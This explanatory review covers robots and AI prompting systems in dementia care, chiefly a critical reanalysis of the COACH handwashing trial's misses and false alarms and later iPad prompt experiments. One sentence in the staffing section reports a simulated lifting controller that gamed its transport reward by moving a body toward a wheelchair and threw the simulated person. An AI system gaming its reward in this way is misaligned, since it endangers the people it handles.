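# Robots and AI decision support in dementia care: safety, dignity and testing before use

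## What help with daily activities involves and which machines offer it

Dementia is an acquired decline in memory, language, judgement or other mental abilities that interferes with daily life and usually worsens over several years. Various brain diseases cause it, most often Alzheimer's disease. Hanniffy and Kelly (2025) report in *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* that over 57 million people have a diagnosis, with 10 million new cases a year.

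Much of the care that people with dementia need is help with basic self-care tasks, which health professionals call activities of daily living, or ADLs. The Katz Index, one of the oldest scales for rating them, covers six: bathing, dressing, toileting, feeding, continence and transfer (moving between, for example, a bed and a chair). *Review of Alzheimer's disease scales* separates these from "instrumental" activities such as shopping, cooking and handling money, which people with dementia tend to lose earlier. Engineers have built machines to help with most of the six and with taking medicine, as well as software to advise paid and unpaid carers.

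### Where a task breaks down

Brushing one's teeth takes several small steps, and dementia can disrupt the task at almost any of them. Clinicians in focus groups for *A Mixed Reality Cognitive Orthosis to Support Older Adults* described people who do not start a task without a cue, and others who start but lose their place, washing the same part of the body two or three times or believing that they have already eaten. People may also carry out every step properly but in the wrong order. *The tool in the brain* gives the examples of putting a kettle on with no water in it and brushing with no paste on the brush.

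Problems with perception, movement or language can also make daily activities difficult. A person with agnosia may look at a toothbrush and not recognise it. Apraxia is the loss of learned, skilled movements, and aphasia affects language, often including the ability to follow an instruction. The British charity Alzheimer's Society explains in *Toilet problems, continence and dementia* that messages between the brain and the bladder may stop working properly, so that a person does not notice a full bladder. Someone who does notice may mistake a wastepaper basket for the toilet, or forget how to undo their clothes.

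Many of these failures look the same from the outside, with a person standing at a basin and doing nothing, but they call for different help. A spoken reminder may be enough for someone who has lost their place in the task, but it is useless to someone who no longer follows speech. A machine that detects only that a person is standing still cannot distinguish between these two cases.

### Stages, scores and bad afternoons

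Alzheimer's Society's *Stages of dementia and progression* divides the condition into early, middle and late stages, also called mild, moderate and severe. In the early stage, a person manages many things alone or with a little support. In the middle stage, they start to need help with washing, dressing and going to the toilet. In the late stage, eating, drinking and moving around become hard too. The stages overlap, and symptoms may come in a different order or not at all.

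Researchers usually measure impairment with a score, most often from the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of things like knowing the date, recalling three words and copying a drawing. Lower scores mean greater impairment. *Clinical need and practice*, from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, classes Alzheimer's disease as mild at scores of 21 to 26, moderate at 10 to 20 and severe below 10. Other researchers use different cut-offs. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Anselmo, Corallo and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the abilities that survive dementia, counts every score below 18 as severe, so a person who scores 15 can be classed as having moderate dementia in one paper and severe dementia in another. When a trial reports the actual scores, they are more informative than the label.

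The MMSE score is a poor guide to what someone can do in a bathroom, because the test does not cover washing or dressing. In a study reviewed by Anselmo and colleagues, Gillioz and colleagues assessed people with advanced Alzheimer's disease who lived outside institutions and had a mean MMSE score of 7. Only 6.5% managed all the basic ADLs alone, but 53% ate independently and 47% could use the bathroom. A designer of feeding robots who assumed that people with severe dementia cannot feed themselves would have been wrong about half of this group.

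Ability also varies within a week, and sometimes within a day. In dementia with Lewy bodies, the second most common type, up to 90% of people have spells of confusion or reduced alertness. For *Understanding the nature and impact of cognitive fluctuations and sleep disturbances* (2024), Matterson, Wilson-Menzfeld and colleagues interviewed seven people caring for a husband or wife with the condition. One described a man who could be all right in the morning and confused by the afternoon, and another counted five to seven episodes a day. The people they cared for had a mean MMSE of 23, which NICE would class as mild.

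Seven interviews is a small sample, but a larger study suggests that good and bad days are normal in dementia generally. In *Testing the EQ-HWB-9 with seven-day versus today recall periods in dementia*, Buchholz, Engel and colleagues (2026) asked the carers of 74 people in Germany to keep a diary for two weeks. The carers noted a change from the day before in 41% of entries, 187 times for the better and 185 times for the worse. They were judging overall health, not cognition alone. Still, such changes are a problem for any device that someone sets up on a good day and never adjusts.

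### How a skilled carer grades help

Good carers give only as much help as the person needs. They first wait to see whether the person can do the step alone. If not, they hint, then give a plain instruction, then demonstrate, then guide the person's hand, and they do the step themselves only if all of that fails. The spoken, written or pictured cues they use are called prompts, and these can be simple. The Alzheimer Society of Canada's *ASC Tips and Strategies for Toiletting Factsheet* (2025) suggests running a tap to help the person start, and handing them the toilet paper.

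Hanniffy and Kelly taught a formal version of this to three care assistants at a respite centre for people with dementia. The carer gives a verbal prompt and waits three seconds. If the person doesn't respond, the carer adds a gesture, then demonstrates the action, then helps physically, with the same pause each time. The carer doesn't step in when the person acts unprompted. The assistants had worked at the centre for 14 years on average, yet before the training they followed the sequence correctly on only 37% to 52% of the steps in helping someone to stand. During the training phase they reached 80% to 83%. The low starting scores partly reflect that nobody had yet taught them the procedure, and Hanniffy and Kelly did not record whether the residents became any more independent. Their explanation for why staff take over is still convincing. Care workers earn praise for getting through many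 tasks quickly, not for standing and waiting. A machine has no such incentive to hurry, which is perhaps the best argument for automating some of this.

Suppose a man with dementia has a glass of water in front of him and does not drink. A carer can help him drink by lifting the glass to his lips, but if every carer does this at every meal, he stops reaching for the glass and loses a skill that the disease had not yet affected. Researchers call this excess disability. Suppose instead that the carer leaves the glass with him because he drank unaided yesterday. An hour later it is still full, and he may be unable to tell anyone that he is thirsty.

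Anselmo and colleagues suspect that excess disability is common in institutions, where they found that cognitive decline and loss of independence are more closely linked than at home. They blame routines that give residents no chance to use the skills they have. But people also move into care homes because they can no longer cope, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference the routines cause.

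### Four outcomes of a decision to help

At each step, a carer or machine either helps or does not, and the person either needs help or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person needs help | The person does not need help |
|---|---|---|
| **The system helps or raises an alert** | Correct help | False alarm |
| **The system stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

Developers should report missed prompts and unnecessary prompts separately. Suppose a person needs help with two of the ten steps in a washing task. A device that never prompts is right on the other eight, so it is 80% accurate but useless. A device that prompts at every step misses nothing but interrupts the person eight times unnecessarily. Most real systems fall somewhere between, and often a single setting, such as how long to wait before prompting, reduces one error but increases the other. The right setting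 depends on the activity, because an unnecessary reminder about the soap is irritating, whereas a missed alert can leave someone lying on a bathroom floor.

The table doesn't distinguish between kinds of help, as a good carer would, so a spoken hint counts as help even if the person needed a guiding hand. Someone also has to judge whether the person needed help at each step. In dementia this is usually an observer, because the person may be unable to report that they needed help and didn't get it.

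### Types of machine

Prompting systems give cues without a robot body. The best known is COACH, which used a camera to track handwashing and played a recorded cue when the person made a mistake. Simpler systems show the steps on a tablet, as in the experiments in *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia*.

A socially assistive robot helps through speech, gesture or company, without physical force. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Using a Social Robot in Residential Care* describes Tessa, a small flowerpot-shaped robot with lights for eyes, which reads out reminders that a carer or the user types into an app. Tessa follows a set timetable, so whether a reminder helps or is a false alarm depends on how well the timetable fits the person's day.

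Companion robots offer company and nothing else. The most studied is PARO, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch and sound.

Physically assistive robots touch, move, dress or feed a person, so their mistakes can injure that person directly. This is a different kind of risk from that of a mistimed reminder.

Decision support is software that interprets data about a person and advises a carer, or another system, what to do. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* gives the example of Ana, a WhatsApp chatbot for carers in Peru. The seven carers who tried it preferred a version that ran on a language model to an earlier one with fixed rules, although they worried about inaccurate information. The person with dementia may never see such a system, so any bad advice would reach them through someone they trust.

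### Remote operation

In some published studies, a hidden or distant person controlled the robot remotely. Researchers call this set-up "Wizard of Oz" when the participants do not know about it. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025) describes a field that relied on this method in its earlier years and has been moving towards robots that act on their own.

Testing a remotely operated robot lets a team find out how people react to it before spending years building one that works on its own. *Designing Socially Assistive Robots for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementia Patients* (Koutentakis, Pilozzi and Huang, 2020) describes a 2017 study in which ten people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease and their ten carers tried a robot controlled this way, which talked them through washing their hands and making tea. The carers were enthusiastic, but the people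 with dementia mostly saw no need for it. The study is useful evidence about acceptance, though it does not show whether the robot could have spotted a forgotten step, because a human operator was doing that.

### Use and staffing in late 2026

Governments and developers both say they are interested in these machines because the number of old people is growing faster than the number of people willing to look after them. In Japan, 29.6% of the population is now 65 or over, according to official figures that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026). The country lost about 29,000 care workers in 2023 and gained 487 in 2024, and some estimates put the shortfall at around 590,000 by 2040. China had some 320 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, and Chen (2026), in *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern*, cites a projected shortage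 of more than five million care workers within five years. The United States is also short of home care aides, partly because of low pay and high turnover.

The products that people use are modest. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) points out that, apart from robot vacuum cleaners, the nearest thing to a care robot in many older people's homes is a voice assistant on a speaker. Some companies have extended the idea into tabletop companions such as ElliQ. Pepper, a humanoid that talks and gestures, has been on sale for years, but *Innovations in geriatric care* finds limited pilots rather than wide adoption. A care home in Wuzhen, in eastern China, uses a robot to deliver meals and a mobile shower system to bathe bedridden residents. The home's director, whom Chen interviewed for a state-run website, said the system lets one care worker do a job that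 used to take two.

Other machines in the news are research projects, even when they operate in somebody's home. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs a wheeled robot in the home of Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man with dementia, and his wife. It rolls out several times a day to remind him to eat lunch or drink water and to play him an exercise video. The robot, Stretch, is a commercial model, but its use as a carer is experimental.

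Robots that can lift people are further off. In November 2026, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues reported in *Into My Arms* what they believe is the first transfer from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid robot with no human intervention while it moved. The robot, AIREC, lifted a mannequin that weighed 15 kg. Its joints limit it to about 35 kg, less than almost any adult weighs. The team had trained the control program in simulation, where it coped with random shoves to the body, but on the real robot they replayed the movements "open-loop", as a fixed recording without correction along the way. A frightened person who twisted in its arms would be a much harder test. In several simulation runs, a comparison program that earned its transport reward just for bringing the body closer to the wheelchair threw the simulated person.

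Care workers nevertheless want help with lifting. Researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea surveyed 115 nursing home workers in August and September 2026, and the workers rated moving and transferring people as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). The university also asked 104 people aged 65 and over, living in the community, what they wanted, and safety in the bathroom ranked first. When asked about their worries, 41% expected the machines to be hard to use, 32% disliked the idea of a robot touching their body, and 30% feared that fewer people would visit them.

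## Handwashing: what the COACH trial found

COACH (Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting aCtivities in the Home), the best-known prompting system, consists of a camera above the sink, a screen, two speakers and a laptop. A team in Toronto developed it from about 2001 and tested the third version on six care home residents in the summer of 2007. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports the trial's results. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes the software.

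The technology is old, but the trial is still worth studying closely. The team counted both the prompts COACH gave and those it failed to give, so we can work out how often it was wrong and how each kind of mistake affected the person washing their hands.

The team chose handwashing because it is fairly safe and because people with dementia have trouble planning and starting it. They counted five essential steps: turning the water on, using soap, rinsing, turning the water off and drying. The first two steps can happen in either order.

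The first version of COACH, by Mihailidis, Fernie and Barbenel, could track people's hands only if they wore a patterned wristband. Boger, Poupart and colleagues report in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* that, in a trial with ten people, this version raised the number of steps they completed without a carer by about 25%. The next version needed no wristband, but its planning software treated the camera data as always correct. The version in the 2007 trial allowed for the possibility that the data was wrong.

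### From the camera to the prompt

The camera films the sink from the ceiling, and software tracks both hands and the towel by their colour. The software places five small colour samples on each object and moves them with it, keeping them close together without overlapping. If it loses a hand, it looks for skin-coloured patches and starts again from there. Hoey and colleagues checked the tracker on video of two people. It failed in 1.9% of frames for one and 0.8% for the other, and recovered each time within about ten frames.

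The tracker outputs only a rough location for the hands: at the soap, at the taps, under the water, elsewhere in the sink, at the towel or away. COACH has no tap sensor or microphone, so it works out the rest from these locations and how long the hands stay in one place.

From this it estimates the probability that the hands are dirty, soapy or clean, that they are wet or dry, and that the water is on or off. It also estimates whether the person is aware of what they are doing, what sort of prompt they respond to, and how severe their dementia is. If the hands stay still for a long time, for instance, it lowers its estimate of awareness.

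The software then looks up the best response in a table computed beforehand, called a policy. It can do nothing, call the carer, or say the person's name and play a short recorded prompt. The prompt might be "you're washing your hands. Can you turn the water on?", or a more specific one about turning the silver knobs. The software can also add a video of the action, filmed from the person's viewpoint.

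Hoey and colleagues describe one session in detail. An 89-year-old woman, S8 in the papers, turned on the water, rinsed her hands and reached for the towel without having used soap. After 31 seconds COACH prompted her to use soap, and at 49 seconds it played the soap video, but she ignored both. After about 70 seconds it called the carer, who pointed to the soap, and S8 used it. Two later prompts, to turn the water on and off, began just as she was starting to do those things. The software counted her as having responded to them, which Hoey and colleagues admit may be too generous.

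### The decision model

The planning software is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states. At each step, the system takes an action and the state changes with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. Each change brings a reward or a penalty. "Partially observable" means that the system cannot determine the state with certainty and relies on noisy observations, here mainly the hand locations.

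In place of a known state, the software keeps a belief, b, which gives each possible state s a probability b(s). After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′) × [ Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

The sum in brackets is the predicted probability of each new state s′, given the old belief and the usual effects of the action, before accounting for the camera's observation. Multiplying by Pr(o | s′) then gives more weight to states that fit the observation and less to those that do not. Dividing by Pr(o | b, a), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

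As an invented example, suppose the system estimates a 60% probability that the water is on, and the camera then detects hands under the spout. If that detection is four times as likely with the water on as with it off, the odds that the water is on rise from 60:40 to 240:40, a probability of 86%.

The value of a policy π at belief b is the reward it can expect now plus the value of the beliefs it can expect to reach next:

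V(b) = R(b, π(b)) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, π(b)) V(b′)

Here π(b) is the policy's action at belief b, R is the expected immediate reward, b′ is the updated belief after observation o, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest value at every belief. When the belief is evenly split between two steps, the best action may be to wait a few seconds, because the person's next movement will show which step they are on.

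Eight situations in the task, six activities and 36 combinations of awareness, responsiveness and dementia level make 1,728 states. Tracking other details, such as which prompt came last, brings the total to 207,360, and there are 25 possible actions. No exact method can solve a problem that large, so Hoey and colleagues used an approximate one, which took 42 hours to compute the policy.

The designers built their views about dignity into the system's reward. They gave a large reward for a finished wash and a penalty for every prompt, because they thought prompting makes people feel less independent. The penalty was larger for a specific prompt than for a vague one, and larger for any prompt if the person seemed aware of what they were doing. Two prompts in a row added a further penalty. Calling the carer carried a large penalty if the person was aware or responsive.

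Hoey and colleagues do not print the point values, but Boger and colleagues do for their 2005 model. It added 300 points for a finished wash and 3 for each new step, and deducted 4, 5 or 7 for each prompt, depending on how specific the prompt was. Leaving out the discount, a finished wash with forty needless prompts of the most specific kind still scores better than one that the person abandons without being prompted. Not everyone would accept that trade-off. Boger and colleagues based the values on brief conversations with carers, earlier trials and trying out many versions, and Hoey and colleagues acknowledge that designers should draw such values carefully from carers and users.

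Hoey and colleagues also set the model's probabilities by hand, including how likely a person is to respond to each kind of prompt. They based these figures on their knowledge of the task rather than on records of what people with dementia do at a real sink, although such records existed. Boger and colleagues had coded 21 hours of video, covering 600 sessions in which carers helped people wash their hands, and had used the data to adjust some versions of the earlier model.

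One result suggests that a hand-built model can be badly wrong. The software's "dementia level" was supposed to measure how independently a person could wash their hands. When Hoey and colleagues ran the software on the trial's records afterwards, it gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a resident called S6 belonged in the most impaired of its three categories. S6 had completed all five steps alone throughout the trial, with or without COACH. The only person it placed in the middle category was S5, who needed more help than anyone else with moderate dementia. Mihailidis and colleagues noticed that the ratings followed the residents' MMSE scores and not their handwashing, and proposed that a future COACH might help with diagnosis, which seems optimistic given data from only six people.

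It is also unclear whether the elaborate mathematics improved the system's decisions. In simulation, the POMDP policy scored 4.8 points on average and a set of simple hand-written thresholds scored 4.6, which is not a significant difference. The simulated people behaved exactly as the model assumed, so this was about as favourable a test as the POMDP policy could get.

### Six residents, eight weeks

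Eight people joined the trial and six finished, five women and one man, aged 73 to 92. Of the other two, one left because of unrelated health problems and one because her aggression worried the team. Five of the six had moderate dementia. The sixth, S1, had severe dementia, with an average MMSE score of 4.

Each resident washed their hands once a day on weekdays in a washroom set aside for the study. For two weeks a carer helped as usual, for the next two weeks COACH gave the prompts, and then the team repeated both phases. If COACH works, performance should rise in the first COACH phase, fall when the carer takes over again, and rise in the second COACH phase, a pattern that would be hard to attribute to practice.

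| Resident (average MMSE) | Steps alone, without COACH | Steps alone, with COACH | Carer interactions, without COACH | Carer interactions, with COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (4) | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |
| S3 (15) | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| S4 (12) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| S5 (20) | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| S6 (13) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| S8 (11) | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |

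*Averages per session, with steps out of five, from Mihailidis and colleagues.*

With COACH, the five people with moderate dementia completed 11% more steps on their own, about 4.9 out of five instead of 4.4. They also needed fewer interactions with the carer. The abstract reports a 60% drop and the text 66%. The residents' individual figures give about 60%, or one interaction fewer per wash. A more detailed independence score, out of 35, rose by only 2%. Later work, including the systematic review *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, repeats the 11% and 60% figures.

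Few of the residents had much to gain. S3 and S6 already did nearly everything by themselves, and S4 and S5 account for more than 90% of the fall in carer interactions. The results for S4 and S5 follow the expected pattern. S4 went from 3.6 steps completed alone to 5.0 when COACH was introduced, fell to 4.5 when it was withdrawn, and returned to 5.0 when it was reintroduced. S1 did a little more alone with COACH but needed the carer as much as before, with about 21 interactions a session by the last phase.

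S8 is recorded as completing all five steps alone in every COACH session, which is puzzling. Mihailidis and colleagues write that she consistently left out the soap and would use it only when a human told her to, and in the session that Hoey and colleagues describe, the carer had to point to it. If she completed only four steps alone, the group's gain drops from 11% to about 6%.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the carer stayed in the room only in the phases without COACH. In those phases she prompted whenever she saw fit, and any step she helped with no longer counted as done alone. Hanniffy and Kelly found that carers tend to step in too soon, so part of the improvement with COACH could come from her absence. Mihailidis and colleagues hint at this. They report that residents sometimes carried on correctly after a pause of a few seconds, which they think may be longer than most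 carers would wait.

The counts also suggest that COACH's prompts explain only part of the improvement. Over roughly 100 COACH sessions, the five residents did about 46 more steps alone than they would have done at their earlier rate, but the raters credited only 25 steps to a correct prompt from COACH. A phase with the carer outside and COACH switched off would have helped to separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the carer's absence.

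### Half of the prompts were unnecessary

A researcher went through the videos and sorted COACH's responses, 750 in all, into correct prompts, misses, false alarms and correct silences.

| Step | Correct prompt | Miss | False alarm | Correct silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water on | 16 | 1 | 7 | 117 |
| Soap | 62 | 11 | 107 | 69 |
| Rinse | 15 | 1 | 18 | 87 |
| Water off | 48 | 3 | 18 | 60 |
| Towel | 6 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
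| **Total** | 147 | 18 | 152 | 433 |

The residents needed help 165 times (147 + 18), and COACH missed 18 of these, a miss rate of 10.9%. They needed no help 585 times (152 + 433), but COACH prompted them on 152 of these occasions, a false-alarm rate of 26.0%.

Of the 299 prompts residents heard from COACH, 152 (50.8%) were unnecessary. This share was higher than the 26% false-alarm rate because residents were mostly doing fine, so COACH had more than three times as many chances to interrupt needlessly as to help.

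Mihailidis and colleagues also report that 77% of COACH's responses were correct overall. If COACH had stayed silent every time, it would have scored 78%, because silence was the correct response on 585 of the 750 occasions.

Most of the false alarms, 107 out of 152, were prompts to use the soap. Of these, 59 came after the person had finished the task, mostly while they were drying their hands. The tracking seems to have worked well in these sessions. The fault was in COACH's estimate of the person's progress, which the designers had made drift after several seconds from "finished" back towards "not yet washed", so that the system could recover if it had wrongly registered the person as done. Anyone who dried their hands slowly therefore heard a prompt to start again with the soap. Records of how long people with dementia take to dry their hands could have revealed this problem before the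 trial. The team planned to fix it with a cut-off that would end the session once the hands were very probably clean and dry.

Leaving out the soap step altogether, the false-alarm rate falls to 11%, though about a third of the remaining prompts are still unnecessary.

After a miss, the person usually could not finish alone, and COACH often called the carer. After a false alarm, some residents became irritated or confused. Three of them replied that they had already done the step, and S6 would ask what she had done and then tell COACH to shut up. The irritated or confused residents were then less likely to finish, even if the later prompts were right.

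S6 could wash her hands perfectly well. Mihailidis and colleagues conclude from her results and S3's that COACH does not harm the performance of capable people, and that families could introduce it early in the disease. Her scores stayed at five out of five, but they do not measure how it feels to hear a prompt to use the soap when she has just washed her hands. The designers had included a penalty for reducing independence in COACH's reward function, but they did not measure that loss of independence in the trial.

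### Ignored prompts

The residents ignored 253 of the 299 prompts (85%), including 117 of the 147 correct ones. They generally did notice the prompts. Most looked up at the screen when they heard their name, and most watched the videos to the end.

S8 often replied to the soap prompt with "No thank you, I don't want to." She understood the prompt and was refusing, but COACH could not detect her reply, so it responded as it would to confusion and moved on to a more insistent prompt. A human carer might have accepted the refusal, coaxed her or come back later. S8 followed the carer's instructions but not the recorded ones, and Mihailidis and colleagues accept that people like her may be poor candidates for this kind of device.

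By the end, S1 probably could not use the prompts at all. She acted on 5 of 33 correct prompts in her first two weeks with COACH and on 0 of 40 in her second two weeks. Her MMSE score fell from 5 to 3 during the study. She received about half of all the correct prompts, so her results lower the overall average considerably. The other five participants acted on 25 of 74, or about a third. S4 did best, acting on 60%.

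Late corrections may explain some of the rest. When people did steps in the wrong order, the correction often came several seconds late, and by then they had sometimes completed at least one more wrong step.

Ignoring prompts also protected the residents from COACH's mistakes, because they reacted to only 16 of the 152 false alarms. When they did react, they often went back a step, for instance by soaping clean hands, and then usually needed the carer's help. The resident who suffered from this was S5, who followed prompts more readily than anyone else, whether they were right or wrong. A more persuasive machine therefore needs a lower false-alarm rate. A robot with a friendly face that made the same mistakes as COACH but got people to follow twice as many prompts would also get them to follow twice as many false alarms.

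### A seated resident and a watching carer

To prevent falls, a carer brought each resident to the sink in a wheelchair, and the resident stayed seated. During the COACH phases, the carer watched discreetly from the hallway and went in if COACH called her or if the resident became upset or tried to stand. The team excluded people with a history of violence, severe movement problems or poor hearing. The people with authority to make decisions on the residents' behalf gave written consent.

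A technician also started the software and, after each visit by the carer, typed in which step the person had reached. COACH chose its own prompts, so the technician was not operating it remotely, but it never had to detect the current step itself after an interruption. The error rates are probably lower than they would have been without the technician.

These arrangements limit what the trial can show about safety. Nobody stood at the sink, so it cannot show whether a sudden instruction to go back to the soap makes an unsteady person turn and fall. The carer brought the residents in and asked them to wash, so we don't know whether COACH could get anyone to start. Somebody was always nearby, so the trial did not test what happens to a distressed person when COACH calls for help and no one comes. The one participant who became aggressive left the study, and nobody knows how she would have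 responded to a dozen reminders about soap. In two sessions the carer overrode the system, because the person's wellbeing was at risk or because they were leaving the sink. Hoey and colleagues removed both sessions from their data, although they would have been the most useful ones for assessing safety. About 120 sessions are also far too few to reveal a rare injury.

### Without supervision, and without people with dementia

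Mihailidis and colleagues planned supervised trials in the community from 2009, and Truong and Mihailidis worked with family carers on the design of a home version. Czarnuch, Cohen and colleagues (2013) then tested COACH in a clinic, the Toronto Memory Program, where it ran unsupervised in a washroom from February to May 2012. Twenty people washed their hands 41 times in total, and COACH recognised only 46.6% of the steps they completed. Murali Dharan, Alam and Mihailidis report in *Speech-based prompting system to assist with activities of daily living* that it recognised a finished wash 8 times out of 26.

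The tracker relied on skin colour and failed on people with darker skin, bald people and people with rolled-up sleeves. Since COACH prompts for steps it has not detected, it would presumably have interrupted these people more than others. Czarnuch and Mihailidis (2014), in *Depth image hand tracking from an overhead perspective*, add that colour tracking could not follow people accurately unless the system knew them in advance. This may be why the care home trial, which had the same six residents every day, had gone better. The tracker also could not distinguish a hand passing over the soap from a hand using it. When the researchers replaced the tracker's output with hand positions that people had labelled, the rest of the system performed very well.

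They therefore built a new tracker around a Kinect, a games-console camera that measures depth and so does not depend on skin colour. It recognised 180 of 192 completed steps and wrongly reported only one of 13 skipped steps as done. But they tested it on 30 healthy volunteers connected with the research team. Thirteen is also a very small sample for judging how well the tracker detects skipped steps, which are the reason for having COACH. And healthy volunteers are unlikely to wash the towel in the sink, as some users of earlier versions did.

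Other later work on COACH has the same gap. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (2012) presents a more systematic way to build the decision model and tests the resulting model on handwashing with someone playing the part of a person with dementia. *Affect Control Processes* (2013) adds a model of emotion, meant to fit the prompts better to each individual, but tests it only in simulation.

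In 2021 Murali Dharan and colleagues replaced the camera with a smart speaker that asks people whether they have done each step. Ten healthy adults, with an average age of 29, washed their hands three times each and twice pretended to forget something. The system recognised 121 of the 128 steps they completed, but it also counted 8 of the 22 missed steps as done. This seems a strange direction for dementia care, because the speaker depends on people's own account of what they have just done, and someone who wrongly thinks they have used the soap will say yes.

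COACH was still in testing in 2024. In *Dementia 2.0*, Mihailidis tells Falk that the latest version uses social robots that can speak, gesture, play videos and make eye contact.

Language models have since made the recorded actor unnecessary. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025), the software chooses one of four levels of help, from stating the task, through encouragement and hinting questions, to explicit instructions. A language model then writes the sentence the robot speaks, using a description of what the person has just done. This should make the prompts less repetitive, but they will fit the situation only if the description is accurate, and in the clinic washroom COACH failed to recognise more than half of the steps that people had completed.

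## Prompts and reminder robots tested at home

A prompting device must detect which step a person has reached and then give a cue that gets them to take the next one. COACH had trouble with both tasks. Cannings, Brookman and colleagues set aside the first task to compare cues. In the three experiments of *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* (2024), they put an iPad in people's homes and relied mainly on carers to judge whether each prompt had worked.

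### Spoken instructions, sounds and pictures

Eleven people with dementia, aged 58 to 82, joined the first experiment, ten of them with a carer. Each sat at a table with ten household objects within reach. Five were for the tasks (a glass of water, a toothbrush, a face mask, something warm to wear and a television remote) and five were distractions. The iPad then prompted the person to have a drink, brush their teeth and so on.

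Each prompt showed a written instruction, a simple icon or a photograph. It came with no sound, a sound meant to represent the task, or a recorded voice giving the instruction. The plan was for each person to receive prompts for all five tasks in all nine combinations of image and sound, at five prompts a day.

Carers pressed "useful" if the person picked up the right object and carried out the action, or came close, and "not useful" if not. They rated 353 of 500 prompts (71%) useful. A voice did clearly better than a symbolic sound or silence. Whether the screen showed text, an icon or a photograph made no detectable difference.

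The likely reason is that a spoken sentence names the task, so the person has little to work out. A symbolic sound has to be interpreted, and carers found the sounds too abstract. A written instruction is as explicit as a spoken one, but the person has to look at the screen and read it. The results for individual tasks fit this explanation. About 80% of prompts worked for the water, the toothbrush and the mask, where the picture matched an object on the table. Only 53% worked for the television, where the picture showed a television but the person had to pick up the remote control.

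People with severe dementia did much worse (37%) than everyone else (74% to 81%), though the number of prompts implies that this group had only two people. Cannings and colleagues write in their discussion that even people with severe dementia could respond at least half the time, which is true of their second experiment but not of this one.

These results look far better than those for COACH, whose users acted on only a fifth of its correct prompts. Much of the difference comes from the set-up. The right object was already in front of the person, who was not halfway through something else, and a carer usually sat alongside. The videos show carers asking "what is on the iPad?" or telling the person to brush their teeth. They did this more often on prompts that they then rated not useful, so they were not hiding every failure. But their ratings could still be biased, because they knew which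 prompt had just played and presumably wanted their relative to do well.

Another flaw is that the regressions appear to treat each participant's identification number as a quantity, as if person 10 had twice as much of something as person 5. They therefore don't properly account for hundreds of ratings coming from the same few people. The finding about spoken instructions probably still holds, because each person received every kind of prompt.

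### One prompt or seven

Nine of the eleven participants came back for the second experiment, in which they washed their hands and made a sandwich. The iPad either gave one prompt for the whole task ("Wash and dry your hands") or split the task into three or seven prompts. Each prompt now combined text, an icon and a voice.

| Task | 1 prompt | 3 prompts | 7 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash hands | 82% | 88% | 92% |
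| Make a sandwich | 82% | 79% | 87% |

*Share of prompts that carers rated useful, from Cannings and colleagues.*

None of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers put more weight on another result, that carers gave fewer direct instructions when the task had more prompts, and they conclude that smaller steps make people more independent. That may be right, but they seem to have counted the carer's help prompt by prompt, which favours versions with more prompts. If a carer speaks once while her husband makes a sandwich, she has helped on 100% of the prompts in the one-prompt version but only 14% in the seven-prompt version. Counting her interventions per sandwich would have been fairer.

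The carers' notes are more persuasive than the percentages. Some people used soap only when prompted to, and one made a sandwich with more filling when the iPad went through every step. With a single prompt, one person left the tap dripping and another could not find the towel. For others, seven prompts were too many. One woman wanted to turn on the tap to rinse before the iPad had reached that step, but the sequence was fixed, so the iPad could not skip ahead as a good carer would.

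One wife had been making her husband's lunch for him. After watching him make a sandwich with the prompts, she decided he could make his own lunch from then on. She had not noticed this excess disability until the experiment.

### Getting started

Carers had often drawn people's attention to the iPad, so Cannings and colleagues used the third experiment to test alerts that might do this instead. Seventeen people with dementia took part for two weeks, 16 of them with a carer, who was meant to sit in the next room. Each day the iPad played an alert and then gave six instructions for colouring in a picture, which the researchers could score afterwards. The alert was a soft tune, sometimes followed by a voice announcing a new activity, and on some days the screen also flashed.

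Neither the voice nor the flashing made any difference. Independent raters who watched the videos found that people started by themselves in 43% of sessions, compared with 63% in the carers' notebooks. The two figures cover slightly different sets of sessions, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap suggests that carers remember or record more independence than raters see on video, and the first two experiments relied mainly on carers' ratings.

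Even the 43% figure would probably be lower in ordinary life, because the raters noticed that people were often already sitting at the iPad waiting for it to begin. Every session opened with an alert of some kind, so nobody knows how many people would have started without one.

An alert helps only if the person notices it, understands that it is for them and knows what to do next. One carer described a woman who knew that something was buzzing but not whether to press the iPad or the colouring book. A carer can solve these problems by walking over and pointing. Carers suggested a wearable device that would speak wherever the person was, and a voice-controlled machine.

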